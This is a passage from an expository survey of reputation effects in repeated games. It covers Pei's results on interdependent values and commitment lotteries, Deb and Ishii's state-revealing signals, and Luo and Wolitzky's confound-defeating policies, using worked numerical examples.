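Suppose instead that the committed type has probability 0.5 per cent, the strategic low-quality type 1 per cent, and the strategic high-quality type 98.5 per cent. The ratio is 2, so the firm fails the test. If about 0.5 per cent of the strategic high-quality firms work in the first period, customers who see high effort put the chance of high quality at one half, as before. With η at most 0, the rest of the bad equilibrium still works, and the high-quality firm earns 0. Yet customers start out 99 per cent sure of high quality, just as they do in the market that passed the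 test.

The test is stricter if committed firms may have low quality. If a quarter of the firms committed to high effort had low quality, trusting a committed firm would be worth only ¾ − ¼ = ½ to a customer. The committed type would then have to be more than twice as likely as the strategic low-quality type.

Pei points out that the result can be read in two ways. If customers were sure of the product's quality and thought that the firm might be committed, the old guarantee still holds after they develop a slight doubt about quality, provided the doubt is small compared with the chance of commitment. But if they were already unsure about quality, introducing a tiny chance that the firm is committed is not enough to restore the guarantee for every payoff function. Both the doubt and the chance of commitment may be small, so the result depends on their ratio.

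### Commitment to a lottery

With private values, a sufficiently patient firm could do better by following a lottery than by always working. Pei (2022), in *Reputation for playing mixed actions*, studies such policies when a lasting hidden state affects observers. His example is an ethical firm that gives good service unless its worker is sick. Customers see the service but not the sickness, so the firm seems to them to follow a lottery.

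Pei's test is harder for lotteries to pass in the product choice game, because occasional low effort reduces a customer's gain from trusting a high-quality firm and increases her loss from trusting a low-quality one. If the committed type has high quality and exerts high effort with probability p, a customer who trusts it gains 2p − 1. She loses 2 − p by trusting a low-quality firm that follows the same lottery. Applying the test to the shares in the earlier table gives the following requirements.

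| Share of periods with high effort | High-quality firm's payoff once trusted | How much likelier the committed type must be than the strategic low-quality type |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | more than 1 time |
| 75% | 1.25 | more than 2.5 times |
| 60% | 1.40 | more than 7 times |
| 51% | 1.49 | more than 74.5 times |

The most profitable lottery needs by far the largest prior on the committed type.

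Even a firm that passes the test can't rely on imitating the committed type. When the policy is a single action, the committed type takes it with certainty, so no strategic type can be more likely to take it, and the likelihood ratios fall or stay the same each time the firm does. But under a lottery, a strategic type may take one of the actions more often than the committed type does, and seeing that action then raises that type's ratio.

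For example, suppose that the committed type works 75 per cent of the time and the strategic low-quality type is 0.35 times as likely as the committed type, which is below the limit of 1/2.5 = 0.4. If customers expect all strategic low-quality firms to work in the first period, working raises this ratio to 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. The firm could then lose customers' trust even if they were sure that it would follow the lottery from then on. Shirking reduces the ratio to 0, so in this case the firm should start by shirking.

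When the firm follows the committed type's lottery, the ratio does not rise on average. Here the average is 0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 0, which is 0.35 again. At least one action in the lottery must therefore keep the ratio from rising. Pei proves that the firm can keep the ratio within the limit and still take each action about as often as the lottery would. Customers' forecasts of the firm's conduct are also close to the lottery in all but a limited number of periods. He notes that earlier reputation results all relied on the firm imitating a commitment type.

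When there are two unfavourable states, each action in the lottery may make customers more suspicious of a different one. In Pei's example, a firm chooses high, intermediate or low effort, and customers choose between a good product and two mediocre ones. In the favourable state, customers want the good product if the firm works hard. In each of the two unfavourable states, they want a different mediocre product. Each unfavourable strategic type is 2.5 times as likely as the committed type. Customers prefer the good product as long as they can't tell which mediocre one would suit them, so their uncertainty between the two unfavourable states helps the firm.

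If the committed type always chooses high effort, the firm in the favourable state secures its commitment payoff of 1. If the committed type instead chooses intermediate effort one time in eight, the commitment payoff rises to 9/8, but Pei constructs an equilibrium in which the firm in the favourable state gets only about 0.5. In this equilibrium, one unfavourable type starts with high effort and the other with intermediate effort. High effort raises the first type's ratio from 2.5 to about 2.9, and intermediate effort raises the second type's ratio to 20. Both ratios are above the limit of about 2.56, so customers buy a mediocre product after either action. Low effort shows that the firm is not the committed type.

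The problem remains even when the lottery is close to constant high effort. Whenever the chance of intermediate effort is above zero and at most one in eight, Pei finds an equilibrium in which a patient firm's payoff is at most about 0.75. A tiny change in the committed type's behaviour can therefore raise the commitment payoff slightly yet reduce the payoff the firm can guarantee by at least a quarter.

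Pei's test for lotteries avoids this by dividing each unfavourable type's ratio by the limit that would apply if that type were the only unfavourable one, and requiring the results to sum to less than 1. In the example, each type contributes about 0.98, so the sum is nearly 2. With only one unfavourable state, the test is the same as the one for a single action.

Noisy records weaken the guarantee further. Pei (2021), in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, the preprint of the 2022 paper, sketches a bound for the case in which observers see only a noisy signal that still lets them identify the policy in the long run. The long-run player then secures 1 − χ times its commitment payoff plus χ times the worst payoff it could get while following the policy, where χ is the sum from the test. It can no longer secure the full commitment payoff because it does not control which signals observers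 see.

In the product choice game, that worst payoff is −1. If the committed type has probability 2 per cent and the strategic low-quality type has probability 1 per cent, χ is one half. The bound is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, which is no better than the minmax payoff. The same firm would secure 1 if its effort were visible. If the committed type were ten times as likely as the strategic low-quality type, the bound would be 0.8.

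Pei argues that even a more elaborate policy, such as an opening pattern of effort that only committed high-quality firms follow, can fail depending on what else observers suspect. For any such policy, another produces the same records with the states swapped, so that low-quality firms follow the pattern meant for high-quality ones. If observers think the swapped policy is much more likely, they will take the pattern as a sign of low quality. Deb and Ishii, whose work Pei discusses, avoid the problem by assuming that observers also receive a public signal from which they can learn the state.

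## When a lasting hidden state leaves the reputation intact

The bad equilibrium of the product choice game exists only if effort costs the high-quality firm at least as much as the low-quality firm. Pei shows that if effort costs the high-quality firm less and that firm is patient, it earns more than its minmax payoff in every equilibrium, however rare committed firms are.

### The monotone-supermodular condition

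Pei's condition is about how the state, the long-run player's action and the observers' response combine. There must be a ranking of each, from low to high, for which three things are true:

- The long-run player's payoff u₁(θ, a₁, a₂) falls as its own action a₁ rises, and rises as the observers' response a₂ rises. Effort is costly and trust is welcome.
- If θ′ is a higher state than θ, the difference u₁(θ′, a₁, a₂) − u₁(θ, a₁, a₂) grows with a₁ and does not shrink with a₂. Higher actions are relatively more attractive in higher states.
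- Observers' gain from a higher response grows with both θ and a₁. Trust is worth more to them when quality or effort is higher.

In the product choice game, the rankings are high quality over low, high effort over low, and trust over no trust. A customer's gain from trusting is 1 if quality and effort are both high, −1 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. These gains meet the condition's requirement, so the condition holds if η, the low-quality firm's extra cost of effort, is above 0.

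Monotone-supermodularity excludes zero-sum games, in which a reputation for commitment has no value, and also coordination games and games of common interest, in which a reputation would be valuable but can fail. *Supplement to "Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values"* (Pei, 2020) gives an example with two states, each with a different right action. The player and the observers each get 1 if the player takes the right action and observers choose the matching response, a small amount ε if the player takes the wrong action and observers match that, and 0 otherwise. If commitment types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the strategic player always takes the wrong action and everyone gets ε. A player who switched to the right action would look like a strategic player in the other state, where that action is wrong. The condition rules this out because it requires the same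 action to give the player the lower direct payoff in every state.

To support the assumption that η is positive in the toy industry, Pei cites Helpman's work on foreign investment. Toy companies that own their factories abroad tend to have better product safety, and firms that invest abroad this way are usually more productive than those that outsource. This evidence is indirect, since a company that runs factories well may not design toys more cheaply. The sign of η matters a great deal because a patient high-quality firm may earn nothing at η = 0, even if customers are 99 per cent sure of its quality, but secures about 1 at η = 0.01.

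### When high quality is more likely than not

Pei's Theorem 2 covers optimistic priors. A prior is optimistic if observers would want to give the high response when the long-run player takes its highest action in every state where doing so is worthwhile for it. In the product choice game with η between 0 and 1, this means customers think high quality is more likely than not. The theorem also requires that observers have only two responses and that some committed type takes the highest action and deserves the high response. A patient player then secures its payoff from the highest action and the high response, or its minmax payoff if that is greater.

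Suppose η is 1/3. A low-quality firm that exerts high effort then earns 2/3 if customers trust it and −4/3 if they don't. If high quality is more likely than not, the high-quality firm secures 1 and the low-quality firm secures 2/3. The low-quality firm does better than it could by committing to high effort if customers knew its quality, because they would still stay away.

Committed firms can be arbitrarily rare. The likelihood-ratio test requires a guarantee under every payoff function, but when η is positive, the high-quality firm secures a payoff of 1 even in the market that failed the test.

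The proof starts from the fact that a high-quality firm will not give up on effort if a low-quality firm would be willing to keep it up forever. In the product choice game, a firm's discounted average payoff is 2T − cE, where T is the discounted share of periods in which customers trust it, E is the discounted share in which it works, and c is its cost of effort. Suppose that working in every period is optimal for the low-quality firm. Compared with any strategy that involves less effort, it must bring enough extra trust to pay for the extra work:

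2(T₁ − T₂) ≥ (1 + η)(1 − E₂),

where T₁ is the share of trust from always working, and T₂ and E₂ are the shares of trust and effort under the other strategy. The high-quality firm would gain the same extra trust but pay only 1 − E₂ for it. It therefore strictly prefers to keep working.

This is simple because trust is worth 2 to both firms. In other games, the value of the response can also depend on the state. Liu and Pei (2020), in *Monotone equilibria in signaling games*, show that the usual Spence–Mirrlees condition, under which higher types are more willing to take higher actions, then does not rule out equilibria in which a higher type takes a lower action. Pei's stronger condition rules them out when there are two possible responses.

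There are two cases, depending on whether always working is optimal for the low-quality firm. If it is, Pei calls the equilibrium regular. In a regular equilibrium, every high-quality strategic firm works as long as its record is clean, so a clean record can never make customers more pessimistic about quality.

The number of refusals is therefore limited. Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 possible firms have high quality, and all of them work. A customer will refuse only if at least 20,000 of the 40,000 low-quality firms are about to shirk. If they shirk, at most 20,000 low-quality firms still have clean records, but the next customer would refuse only if 40,000 of them were about to shirk, so at most one customer refuses. At δ = 0.99, the high-quality firm gets at least 0.98 and the low-quality firm at least 0.65.

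### Equilibria in which effort is still bad news

An equilibrium is irregular if every strategic low-quality firm would rather shirk at some point than work forever. High-quality firms may then give up first, and high effort can still be a sign of low quality.

Pei constructs an example with a positive η and a prior on high quality above 10/11. Suppose the prior is 95 per cent. In the first period, few strategic firms work, but low-quality ones are nearly five times as likely to as high-quality ones. For every six committed firms that work, four strategic high-quality firms and one strategic low-quality firm also work. After seeing high effort, customers therefore lower the probability they assign to high quality from 95 per cent to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

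Effort is bad news here, but it leaves customers well above one half. Pei proves that in an irregular equilibrium a clean record can never make strategic low-quality firms more likely than strategic high-quality ones. The argument is easiest if customers see only the firm's past actions:

1. Suppose some clean record did make customers think low quality was more likely. Since all strategic low-quality firms eventually shirk, customers who see a long enough clean record become optimistic again. There is therefore a last clean record that leaves them pessimistic.
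2. If the firm works at that point, customers become optimistic. Their beliefs cannot rise on average, so there must be some firms that shirk at that point and leave customers pessimistic.
3. At least one type among those firms earns only its minmax payoff afterwards, because customers who think low quality is more likely don't want to buy even from a firm that works.
4. That type could have worked instead. Every later clean record would have left customers optimistic, and it would have earned close to its payoff from working with customers' trust. It was therefore a mistake to shirk, which contradicts equilibrium.

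When customers also see what earlier customers did, there may be no last pessimistic record. For this case, Pei shows that each return from pessimism to optimism requires some minimum share of strategic firms to abandon their clean records, so there can be only finitely many returns. But a firm would abandon its record at a return only if it expected another period of pessimism to follow, which would imply infinitely many returns, a contradiction.

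Once beliefs have this floor, the usual counting argument works again, but it gives a weaker bound than under private values. In the product choice game, Pei's bound implies that each refusal eliminates strategic firms whose total probability is at least half the committed type's prior. If that prior is 1 per cent, there could be about 200 refusals, compared with six when customers know that quality is high. At δ = 0.999, this lowers the high-quality firm's guarantee from 0.99 to about 0.64, and the guarantee reaches 0.96 only at δ = 0.9999. These numbers come from a general bound and could probably be improved, but they suggest that doubt about quality can make the firm wait much longer for its payoff.

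The firm cannot secure more than Theorem 2 gives it. Suppose it could also choose a cheaper, medium level of effort, and customers who knew that quality was high would trust a firm that chose it. Under private values, the firm could secure the higher payoff from medium effort by imitating a type committed to it. But when commitment types are rare and there is a low-quality state in which customers want to stay away, Pei finds an equilibrium in which no type earns more than the larger of its minmax payoff and its payoff from the highest effort with trust. The firm therefore has to exert the highest effort to be sure of being better off.

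### When low quality is more likely

Now suppose customers think there is only a 40 per cent chance that a firm is high-quality. If all firms worked, customers would stay away, because they would lose more from low-quality firms than they gained from high-quality ones. Some low-quality firms must therefore reveal themselves before customers will trust any firm.

Pei's Theorem 3 shows that if commitment types are rare and the firm is patient, there is only one way for this to happen. With η = 1/3 and 100,000 possible firms, ignoring the few committed ones:

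1. All 40,000 high-quality firms work in every period.
2. Of the 60,000 low-quality firms, 40,000 work in every period and 20,000 shirk in every period. Each low-quality firm chooses at random in the first period, working with probability 2/3, and then sticks to its choice.
3. The first customer stays away. Customers who later see a clean record know that it is equally likely to come from a high-quality or a low-quality firm, so they are indifferent. Customers who see low effort stay away.
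4. The low-quality firm must be indifferent between working and shirking. If customers trust a working firm in a discounted share r of periods, this means (2/3)r − (4/3)(1 − r) = 0, so r is 2/3.
5. The high-quality firm then earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−1) = 1/3, and the low-quality firm earns 0.

Only the discounted frequency of trust is fixed, so the probability that customers trust the firm could be the same in every period after the first or vary across periods.

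The same calculation for other values of η between 0 and 1 gives a frequency of trust of (1 + η)/2 and a payoff for the high-quality firm of η, which is exactly its cost advantage. If the two firms' costs are nearly equal, customers must refuse about half the time so that not every low-quality firm works, and the high-quality firm earns almost nothing. If η is above 1, a low-quality firm would lose money by working even if customers always trusted it. Theorem 2 then applies whatever the prior, so the high-quality firm secures a payoff of 1 even if customers initially think its quality is probably low.

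Pei finds that, when there are more than two states, the player always takes its highest action in states above a cutoff state and its lowest action in states below it. The player randomises only at the cutoff.

### Why there is only one pattern of behaviour

After seeing high effort in the first period, customers must believe that the chance of high quality is 50 per cent. If they thought it was higher, a firm that kept working would soon win their trust almost all the time. Every low-quality firm would then want to work, so high effort would give customers no reason to raise their belief above 40 per cent. If they thought it was lower, some low-quality firm that had worked would earn nothing afterwards and would have done better not to work.

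Low effort can't make customers more optimistic about quality. If it did, high effort would have to make them even more pessimistic. At least one type of firm that chose high effort would then get its minmax payoff afterwards, so it would have preferred low effort. A firm that chooses low effort is therefore sure to get its minmax payoff from then on.

The possibility of commitment makes the reward for effort equally certain, because a firm that keeps working must eventually win the trust of customers who are optimistic about quality. Without that possibility, customers could refuse forever in some equilibria, even after a clean record had made them optimistic. This also explains why no low-quality firm gives up later. If some did, customers would become optimistic about the firms still working and trust them, so the firms that gave up would have done better to keep working.

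Under private values, or when customers are optimistic about quality, no such punishment is certain, so whether the firm wants to keep working depends on the equilibrium. In the irregular equilibrium described above, for example, every strategic firm that works in the first period shirks in the second, while the customer trusts it. High effort can be good or bad news, depending on the equilibrium. The theorems therefore predict that firms customers doubt will behave consistently, but allow that firms they think well of may behave erratically. Pei proposes to test this contrast with toy recalls.

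Pei points out that the reputation also lasts in the pessimistic case. Since all the firms that worked in the first period keep working, customers learn nothing more, and the probability they assign to the committed type never falls, though it stays small. If 1 per cent of high-quality firms are committed to effort, they make up 400 of the 80,000 firms with clean records, or 0.5 per cent.

### The jump at one half

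The table shows the limiting results for η = 1/3 and very rare commitment types.

| Prior chance of high quality | Low-quality firms that always work | High-quality firm's payoff | Low-quality firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 40% | 67% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 49% | 96% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 51% | depends on the equilibrium | at least 1 | at least 2/3 |

Raising the prior from 10 to 49 per cent does not change either firm's payoff. It only increases the share of low-quality firms that can work without making customers refuse altogether. Raising it from 49 to 51 per cent adds at least 2/3 to both payoffs, because customers no longer need any low-quality firms to reveal themselves. A small piece of bad news can therefore greatly reduce the payoff of a firm just above one half, while a firm well below that level gains little from slightly good news.

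The high-quality firm still benefits from its reputation when customers are pessimistic. If firms of both qualities could publicly commit to high effort, pessimistic customers would stay away, and neither firm could get more than 0 from a promise. In the repeated game, the high-quality firm gets 1/3. Pei shows that this is the most a patient firm could get in any equilibrium without commitment types, so a small chance of commitment selects the firm's best equilibrium payoff.

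### What the two theorems assume

Observers choose between only two responses, so the proof can describe all their future behavior with one number, the frequency of trust. With three responses, such as a large order, a small order and no order, a firm might have to compare a steady flow of small orders with a mixture of large orders and refusals. High-quality and low-quality firms could rank these differently even if both preferred larger orders. Pei extends the theorems to three or more responses in a working paper.

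Observers also see every past action without error. The proofs track what customers believe after an unbroken record of the highest action, but noise would eventually break any firm's record. Pei does allow for the possibility that nobody sees the firm's effort when nobody buys. The theorems still hold if a small fraction of customers always buy, whatever they have seen, because their purchases keep the record going. In the toy industry, the record would consist of product reviews.

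Finally, observers get no outside news about the state once the game has begun. They start with public information such as the company's name and advertising, but Pei argues that a brand name can leave a good deal of doubt. He cites a newspaper report that about half of Mattel's toy revenue came from toys made in its own plants, so parents who knew the brand could still be unsure who had made a particular toy. If parents received regular news about suppliers, a different kind of guarantee would be possible.

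### When public signals can reveal the state

Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, study observers who do not know how to interpret what they see. In their motivating example, a firm wants a reputation for environmentally friendly products. Consumers see eco-labels but can't always tell which are genuine certificates and which are worthless. The state determines how the firm's conduct affects public signals, and may also affect payoffs.

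Reputation building can fail here in the same way. In the paper's first example, observers respond well only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the state is favourable and that the player is taking the good action. The good action in the favourable state produces the same distribution of signals as the bad action in the other state. Suppose the strategic player always takes the bad action, and the committed type in the favourable state is less than two-thirds as likely as the strategic type in the other state. Signals never change the ratio of these two probabilities, so observers never respond well and the player gets 0. If observers knew that the state was favourable, a patient player would secure at least about 1.

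Deb and Ishii then add a costly action that reveals the state. Adding this action does not help if the only committed type always takes the good action, because the bad equilibrium still exists. But if observers think the player might be a type that reveals the state in the first period and takes the good action from then on, a patient strategic player can avoid the bad equilibrium by imitating that type.

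Their general theorem requires signals to be informative in two ways. Within each state, observers must be able to distinguish actions close to the Stackelberg policy from all other actions. For any true state and any other state, some action, possibly a lottery, must also produce signals in the true state that no action could reproduce in the other. Under these conditions, a patient player gets at least the Stackelberg payoff of the true state in every equilibrium. The theorem does not require an optimistic prior or any assumption about which state makes the desired action less burdensome.

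However, observers must give some probability to an unusual committed type, which alternates between informing them about the state and taking the desired action. With two states, each round begins with two periods of signalling, followed by one period of the desired action in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. After 100 rounds, the type has spent only 200 of 5,250 periods on signalling, so the payoff a patient player loses by signalling becomes negligible.

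The signalling has to recur because a fixed amount of evidence may be too little to overcome observers' initial doubts. In one of Deb and Ishii's examples, each possible committed type signals for t periods and then takes the desired action forever. Each period of signalling raises the odds of this type, relative to a bad type in the other state, by a factor of at most 3/2. If the prior odds fall by a factor of 4 for each extra period of signalling, the odds for the type that signals for t periods are at most (3/8)ᵗ, and the odds for all such types together are at most 3/5. This is too low to persuade observers, however long the player signals before stopping. A type that keeps returning to signalling produces unlimited evidence, which eventually outweighs any prior.

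A simpler type is enough when the desired action itself reveals the state. In the product choice game, suppose an independent laboratory regularly published safety tests, and high-quality products passed more often than low-quality ones regardless of the firm's effort. A high-quality firm could then imitate a type that always works and let the tests reveal its quality. It would secure at least 1 even if η were negative and customers started out pessimistic. The low-quality firm would be guaranteed only its own Stackelberg payoff of 0, rather than the 2/3 it secures when customers are optimistic and have no test results.

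The high-quality firm must be more patient when news arrives more slowly. If high-quality products pass 90 per cent of tests and low-quality products pass 80 per cent, the relative entropy is 0.037 per test, and it would take about 63 tests on average for the evidence to favour high quality by ten to one. That would take a little over a year with weekly tests and about 63 years with annual tests.

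## Testing a policy that depends on private signals

The toy company's quality never changed, so parents could form a view of it over many periods. Other private facts last only a day. A chef's fish may be fresh on Monday and stale on Tuesday, and a noise at the border tonight does not help predict what will happen tomorrow. The policies worth having then depend on the day's facts, such as cooking carefully when the fish is good or fighting only when attacked. Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear strategy, wrote in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." A reputation for frequent shooting would not help someone who makes that threat.

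Luo and Wolitzky (*Econometrica*, November 2025) study a long-run player who gets a new private signal in every period and then acts. Observers see the past actions but never the signals. They can learn how often the player takes each action (the marginal distribution, which gives the paper its title), but not whether each action was the right one for the signal. If they also saw the past signals, Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee would still apply.

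### A defender with an imperfect alarm

In the paper's main example, a defender meets a new challenger in every period, who either attacks or stays peaceful. The defender has an alarm that is right with probability p, strictly between 1/2 and 1. The defender then fights or holds back. Later challengers see whether the defender fought, but not whether the alarm sounded.

| Defender's payoff | No alarm | Alarm |
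|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | y |
| Fight | x | 0 |

| Challenger's payoff | Stay peaceful | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds back | 1 | 1 + g |
| Defender fights | −l | 0 |

Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, and g and l are positive. In any single period, the defender does better by holding back and the challenger does better by attacking. (The defender's payoff depends on the alarm and not directly on the attack. Luo and Wolitzky suggest one way to make sense of this: a few challengers act at random, and the alarm is always right about what they did.)

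Suppose p is 0.9, g and l are both 1, and y is 0.3. If the defender fights exactly when the alarm sounds, a peaceful challenger expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and an attacker expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Challengers therefore stay peaceful, and the defender earns 1 except when a false alarm makes it fight. Its commitment payoff is p, or 0.9. A defender that never fights is attacked in every period and earns its minmax payoff of (1 − p) + py, or 0.37.

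Now suppose that challengers think the defender may be committed to fighting after every alarm, but they all attack anyway. The alarm then sounds in 90 per cent of periods, so the committed defender fights 90 per cent of the time. A defender that ignores the alarm and fights at random 90 per cent of the time fights equally often. Challengers who suspect random fighting are right to attack, since staying peaceful would not make a fight less likely, and they cannot learn from the record that their suspicion is wrong. The same confusion can arise however often the alarm sounds, because random fighting can match that frequency.

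Attacking is a 0-confirmed best response to the deterrence policy in Fudenberg and Levine's sense, so their bound is only what that policy earns when everyone attacks, which is 1 − p, or 0.1. The defender could get 0.37 by never fighting, so the bound is useless here. Gossner's version has the same weakness.

### Exchanging the occasions for fighting

Challengers cannot see whether an alarm preceded a fight, but they can work out when the defender would want to fight. A defender that sometimes fights without an alarm and sometimes holds back after one could swap its actions on two such occasions, holding back without the alarm and fighting after it. Its total payoff from the two occasions would change from x + y to 1 + 0. It would fight as often as before, so later challengers would see the same record and treat it the same way. The swap is therefore worth 1 − (x + y) to the defender today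 and does not reduce its later payoffs.

If x + y is below 1, the defender gains from every such exchange, so a strategic defender makes every one it can. If x + y is above 1, it gains from the opposite exchange, moving its fights from periods with an alarm to periods without one. Fighting lowers the defender's payoff by y after an alarm and by 1 − x without one, so x + y is below 1 exactly when fighting lowers the payoff less after an alarm.

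The next table compares three policies when every challenger attacks. All three fight in 90 per cent of periods.

| Policy | Fights without an alarm | Fights after an alarm | Payoff if x = 0.5 | Payoff if x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | never | always | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Random fighting | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| Reversed | always | 89% of the time | 0.080 | 0.110 |

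When x is 0.5, a strategic defender that will fight this often would choose the deterrence policy. When x is 0.8, it would choose the reversed policy, which is the worst of the three at deterring attacks.

Luo and Wolitzky call a policy confound-defeating if, against every 0-confirmed best response, it earns strictly more than any other policy with the same frequencies of actions. They find that if x + y is below 1, a patient defender secures p, however small the chance that it is committed to the deterrence policy. If x + y is above 1 and commitment is rare, the defender gets only about its minmax payoff. In the example, the defender secures 0.9 if x is 0.69 but gets only about 0.37 if x is 0.71.

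The value of x matters so much because it determines what challengers believe about a defender that has fought many times. This is true even though a defender that follows the deterrence policy never fights without an alarm and so never earns x. For example, an army that found it easiest to strike neighbours whose troops were at home would struggle to convince anyone that it had struck only in self-defence.

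### The same test as a transport problem

With two signals and two actions, there is only one kind of exchange to check. With more, the defender could rearrange its actions in many ways, and Luo and Wolitzky use the theory of optimal transport to cover all of them at once. The classic problem in that theory is to ship goods from warehouses with fixed stocks to shops with fixed orders at the lowest total cost. Here, each signal is a warehouse whose stock is the signal's probability, and each action is a shop whose order is the frequency that observers see. A policy is a shipping plan. The player chooses γ(s, a), the probability that signal s occurs and it takes action a, to maximise

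Σ γ(s, a) u(s, a),

where the total for each signal and the total for each action are fixed, and u(s, a) is its payoff given how observers respond. In the table above, the stocks are 0.1 for no alarm and 0.9 for an alarm, the orders are 0.1 for holding back and 0.9 for fighting, and the three policies are three ways to fill them.

A policy is confound-defeating if and only if its plan is the only solution to this problem for every 0-confirmed best response. The solution must be unique because a strategic player could otherwise follow a different one and do equally well, and observers would have no reason to rule that out.

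To check a plan without solving the problem, list the pairs of signal and action that it uses. The list is strictly cyclically monotone if, for any pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) on it,

u(s₁, a₁) + u(s₂, a₂) + … + u(sₙ, aₙ) > u(s₁, a₂) + u(s₂, a₃) + … + u(sₙ, a₁),

except where the right-hand side just contains the same pairs again. In other words, passing the actions around any circle of signals must lower the total payoff. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a plan is the unique solution exactly when its list has this property. If some circle does not lower the total, the player can move a little probability around it and do at least as well with a different plan. Conversely, any two plans with the same totals differ by one or more such circles, so if every circle lowers the total, no other plan can match the original.

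A policy can pass every check on pairs of signals and still fail the test. Suppose there are three signals and three actions, and the policy takes the action with the same number as the signal, earning 0 each time. Taking the next action instead (action 2 after signal 1, action 3 after signal 2, action 1 after signal 3) earns 1, and taking the previous one earns −2. Swapping the actions for any two signals therefore gains 1 after one signal and loses 2 after the other, for a total loss of 1. But moving all three actions one step forward gains 3, so the policy fails the test.

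The condition predates its use in reputation theory. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), a survey, traces it to a 1987 result by Rochet on when payments can give people a reason to make the intended choices. If each choice has a price, the prices cancel when we add up the gains and losses around a circle, because each choice appears once before a move and once after it. In the repeated game, the player's future payoff takes the place of the price. Later observers can react to the action but not to the signal, so the future value of an action is the same whichever signal came before it. The test therefore does not involve δ or any details of how observers reward and punish the player.

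*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) applies almost the same test to a single encounter in which the audience knows only how often the sender sends each message. The sender is credible if it cannot gain by reshuffling messages among the states without changing how often each is sent. A credible sender may be indifferent to some reshuffles, whereas a reputation requires a strict loss from every one.

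### When it is enough for the policy to be monotone

In many applications, both signals and actions can be ranked from low to high. The player's payoff is strictly supermodular if, as in Pei's condition, higher actions are relatively more attractive after higher signals, regardless of how observers respond. A policy is monotone if every action possible after a higher signal is at least as high as every action possible after a lower one. A monotone policy may randomise, but two different signals can have at most one action in common.

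Luo and Wolitzky show that when payoffs are strictly supermodular, a policy is confound-defeating if and only if it is monotone. Suppose an inspector has ten grades of evidence and four penalties, and gains more, or loses less, by choosing a harsher penalty over a milder one when the evidence is stronger. We then only have to check that the penalty never falls as the evidence gets stronger, instead of examining every circle of signals.

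The rankings of signals and actions need not be intuitive. If x + y is below 1, the defender's payoff is supermodular when an alarm ranks above no alarm and fighting ranks above holding back, and the deterrence policy is monotone. If x + y is above 1, the payoff is supermodular only if one of the two rankings is reversed. The monotone policies then fight more often without an alarm, which rules out the deterrence policy. If x + y is exactly 1, the player is indifferent between all plans with the same frequencies, and no useful policy passes the test. The same is true when the action is a message that does not directly affect the player's payoff.

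### Why the commitment payoff is secure

Luo and Wolitzky's Theorem 1 shows that a patient player secures the commitment payoff of a policy under three conditions: observers give some probability to a type committed to the policy, the policy is confound-defeating, and no other commitment type that observers consider possible produces the same frequencies of actions. The third condition is demanding in the deterrence game, where a single rival type that fights at random with probability p violates it, but the theorem extends to cases where the desired type is sufficiently salient.

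To prove the theorem, take any equilibrium and ask what the strategic player would earn by following the policy in every period:

1. Observers learn the frequencies. As in the case of noisy reviews, Gossner's bound limits the expected number of periods in which their forecast of the player's action is off by more than a small margin.
2. Observers rule out the other commitment types. Their beliefs must eventually settle down. If a type with different frequencies still had a real chance of being the true one, each new action would keep shifting those beliefs, so its probability must go to zero. Luo and Wolitzky show that the time this takes does not depend on δ or on the equilibrium. Otherwise, the wait might grow as fast as the player's patience.
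3. Observers infer the policy from the frequencies. Only the strategic type and the right commitment type are left. If the strategic type is still reasonably likely, its own frequencies must be close to those of the policy, since the forecast as a whole is nearly right. It must then also be taking its actions after nearly the right signals, because otherwise it could gain by an exchange that nobody would notice. If the strategic type is very unlikely, what it would do hardly affects the observers' choice. In both cases, they respond as they would to the policy itself.
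4. The bad periods are limited in number. The player may get its worst payoff in all of them, but as δ approaches 1 their weight in the discounted average disappears.

Suppose that challengers assign a probability of 1 per cent to the deterrence type and none to any other commitment type, and that x + y is below 1. A strategic defender then either never fights without an alarm or always fights after one. Challengers who attack must therefore be wrong about how often the defender fights. When all of them attack, for instance, the true frequency is 90 per cent, but attacking makes sense only to someone who expects a frequency below about 56 per cent or above about 94 per cent. Each period with a possible attack adds at least 0.0103 to the total forecasting error, which the prior limits to 4.6, so the expected number of such periods is at most 449. The defender is then guaranteed a payoff of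 0.61 at δ = 0.999 and 0.86 at δ = 0.9999. At δ = 0.99, this calculation guarantees nothing above the minmax payoff.

### What observers have to know about the player

The third step of the proof is new. No challenger ever sees evidence that the defender's fights followed alarms. She believes they did because she knows the defender's payoffs, and any other timing would cost the defender money. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee did not require challengers to know those payoffs. Luo and Wolitzky describe the difference by counting the rounds of reasoning players must carry out, where each round discards strategies that make no sense given the previous one. Their result needs three rounds, while the classic results need two.

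The theorem is therefore more fragile in practice than its statement suggests. If x + y is 0.99, the defender gains only 0.01 by moving a fight to the right occasion, yet the theorem guarantees it the same payoff as if x + y were 0.5. A real defender might not bother with so small a gain, and challengers who suspected this could not draw the inference that protects the defender. Challengers may also be unsure of x. Luo and Wolitzky's result extends to several strategic types with different payoffs if they all have the same Stackelberg policy and it is confound-defeating for each of them. This extension does not apply if challengers think that some strategic defenders would rather fight without an alarm.

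Observers must also know what record a committed player would produce. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) finds that, in the standard model with noisy signals, a tiny error about this record can eliminate the benefit of a reputation. If customers expect a committed firm to get slightly better reviews than any firm actually could, a patient strategic firm can never earn more than it could if customers knew that it was strategic. Vong's model has no private signals, so it's not clear how much the same error would hurt the defender, which can fight as often or as rarely as challengers expect.

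Finally, the player's actions must remain visible whatever observers do. Luo and Wolitzky consider clients who decide whether to delegate a decision to an expert, as in Ely and Välimäki's game, but assume that a client who would rather not delegate must still do so with small probability, so the expert's record keeps growing. If the expert's payoff is supermodular, a patient expert secures its payoff from any monotone policy under which clients would want to delegate, as long as Theorem 1's conditions on commitment types hold.

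### The most the player can get

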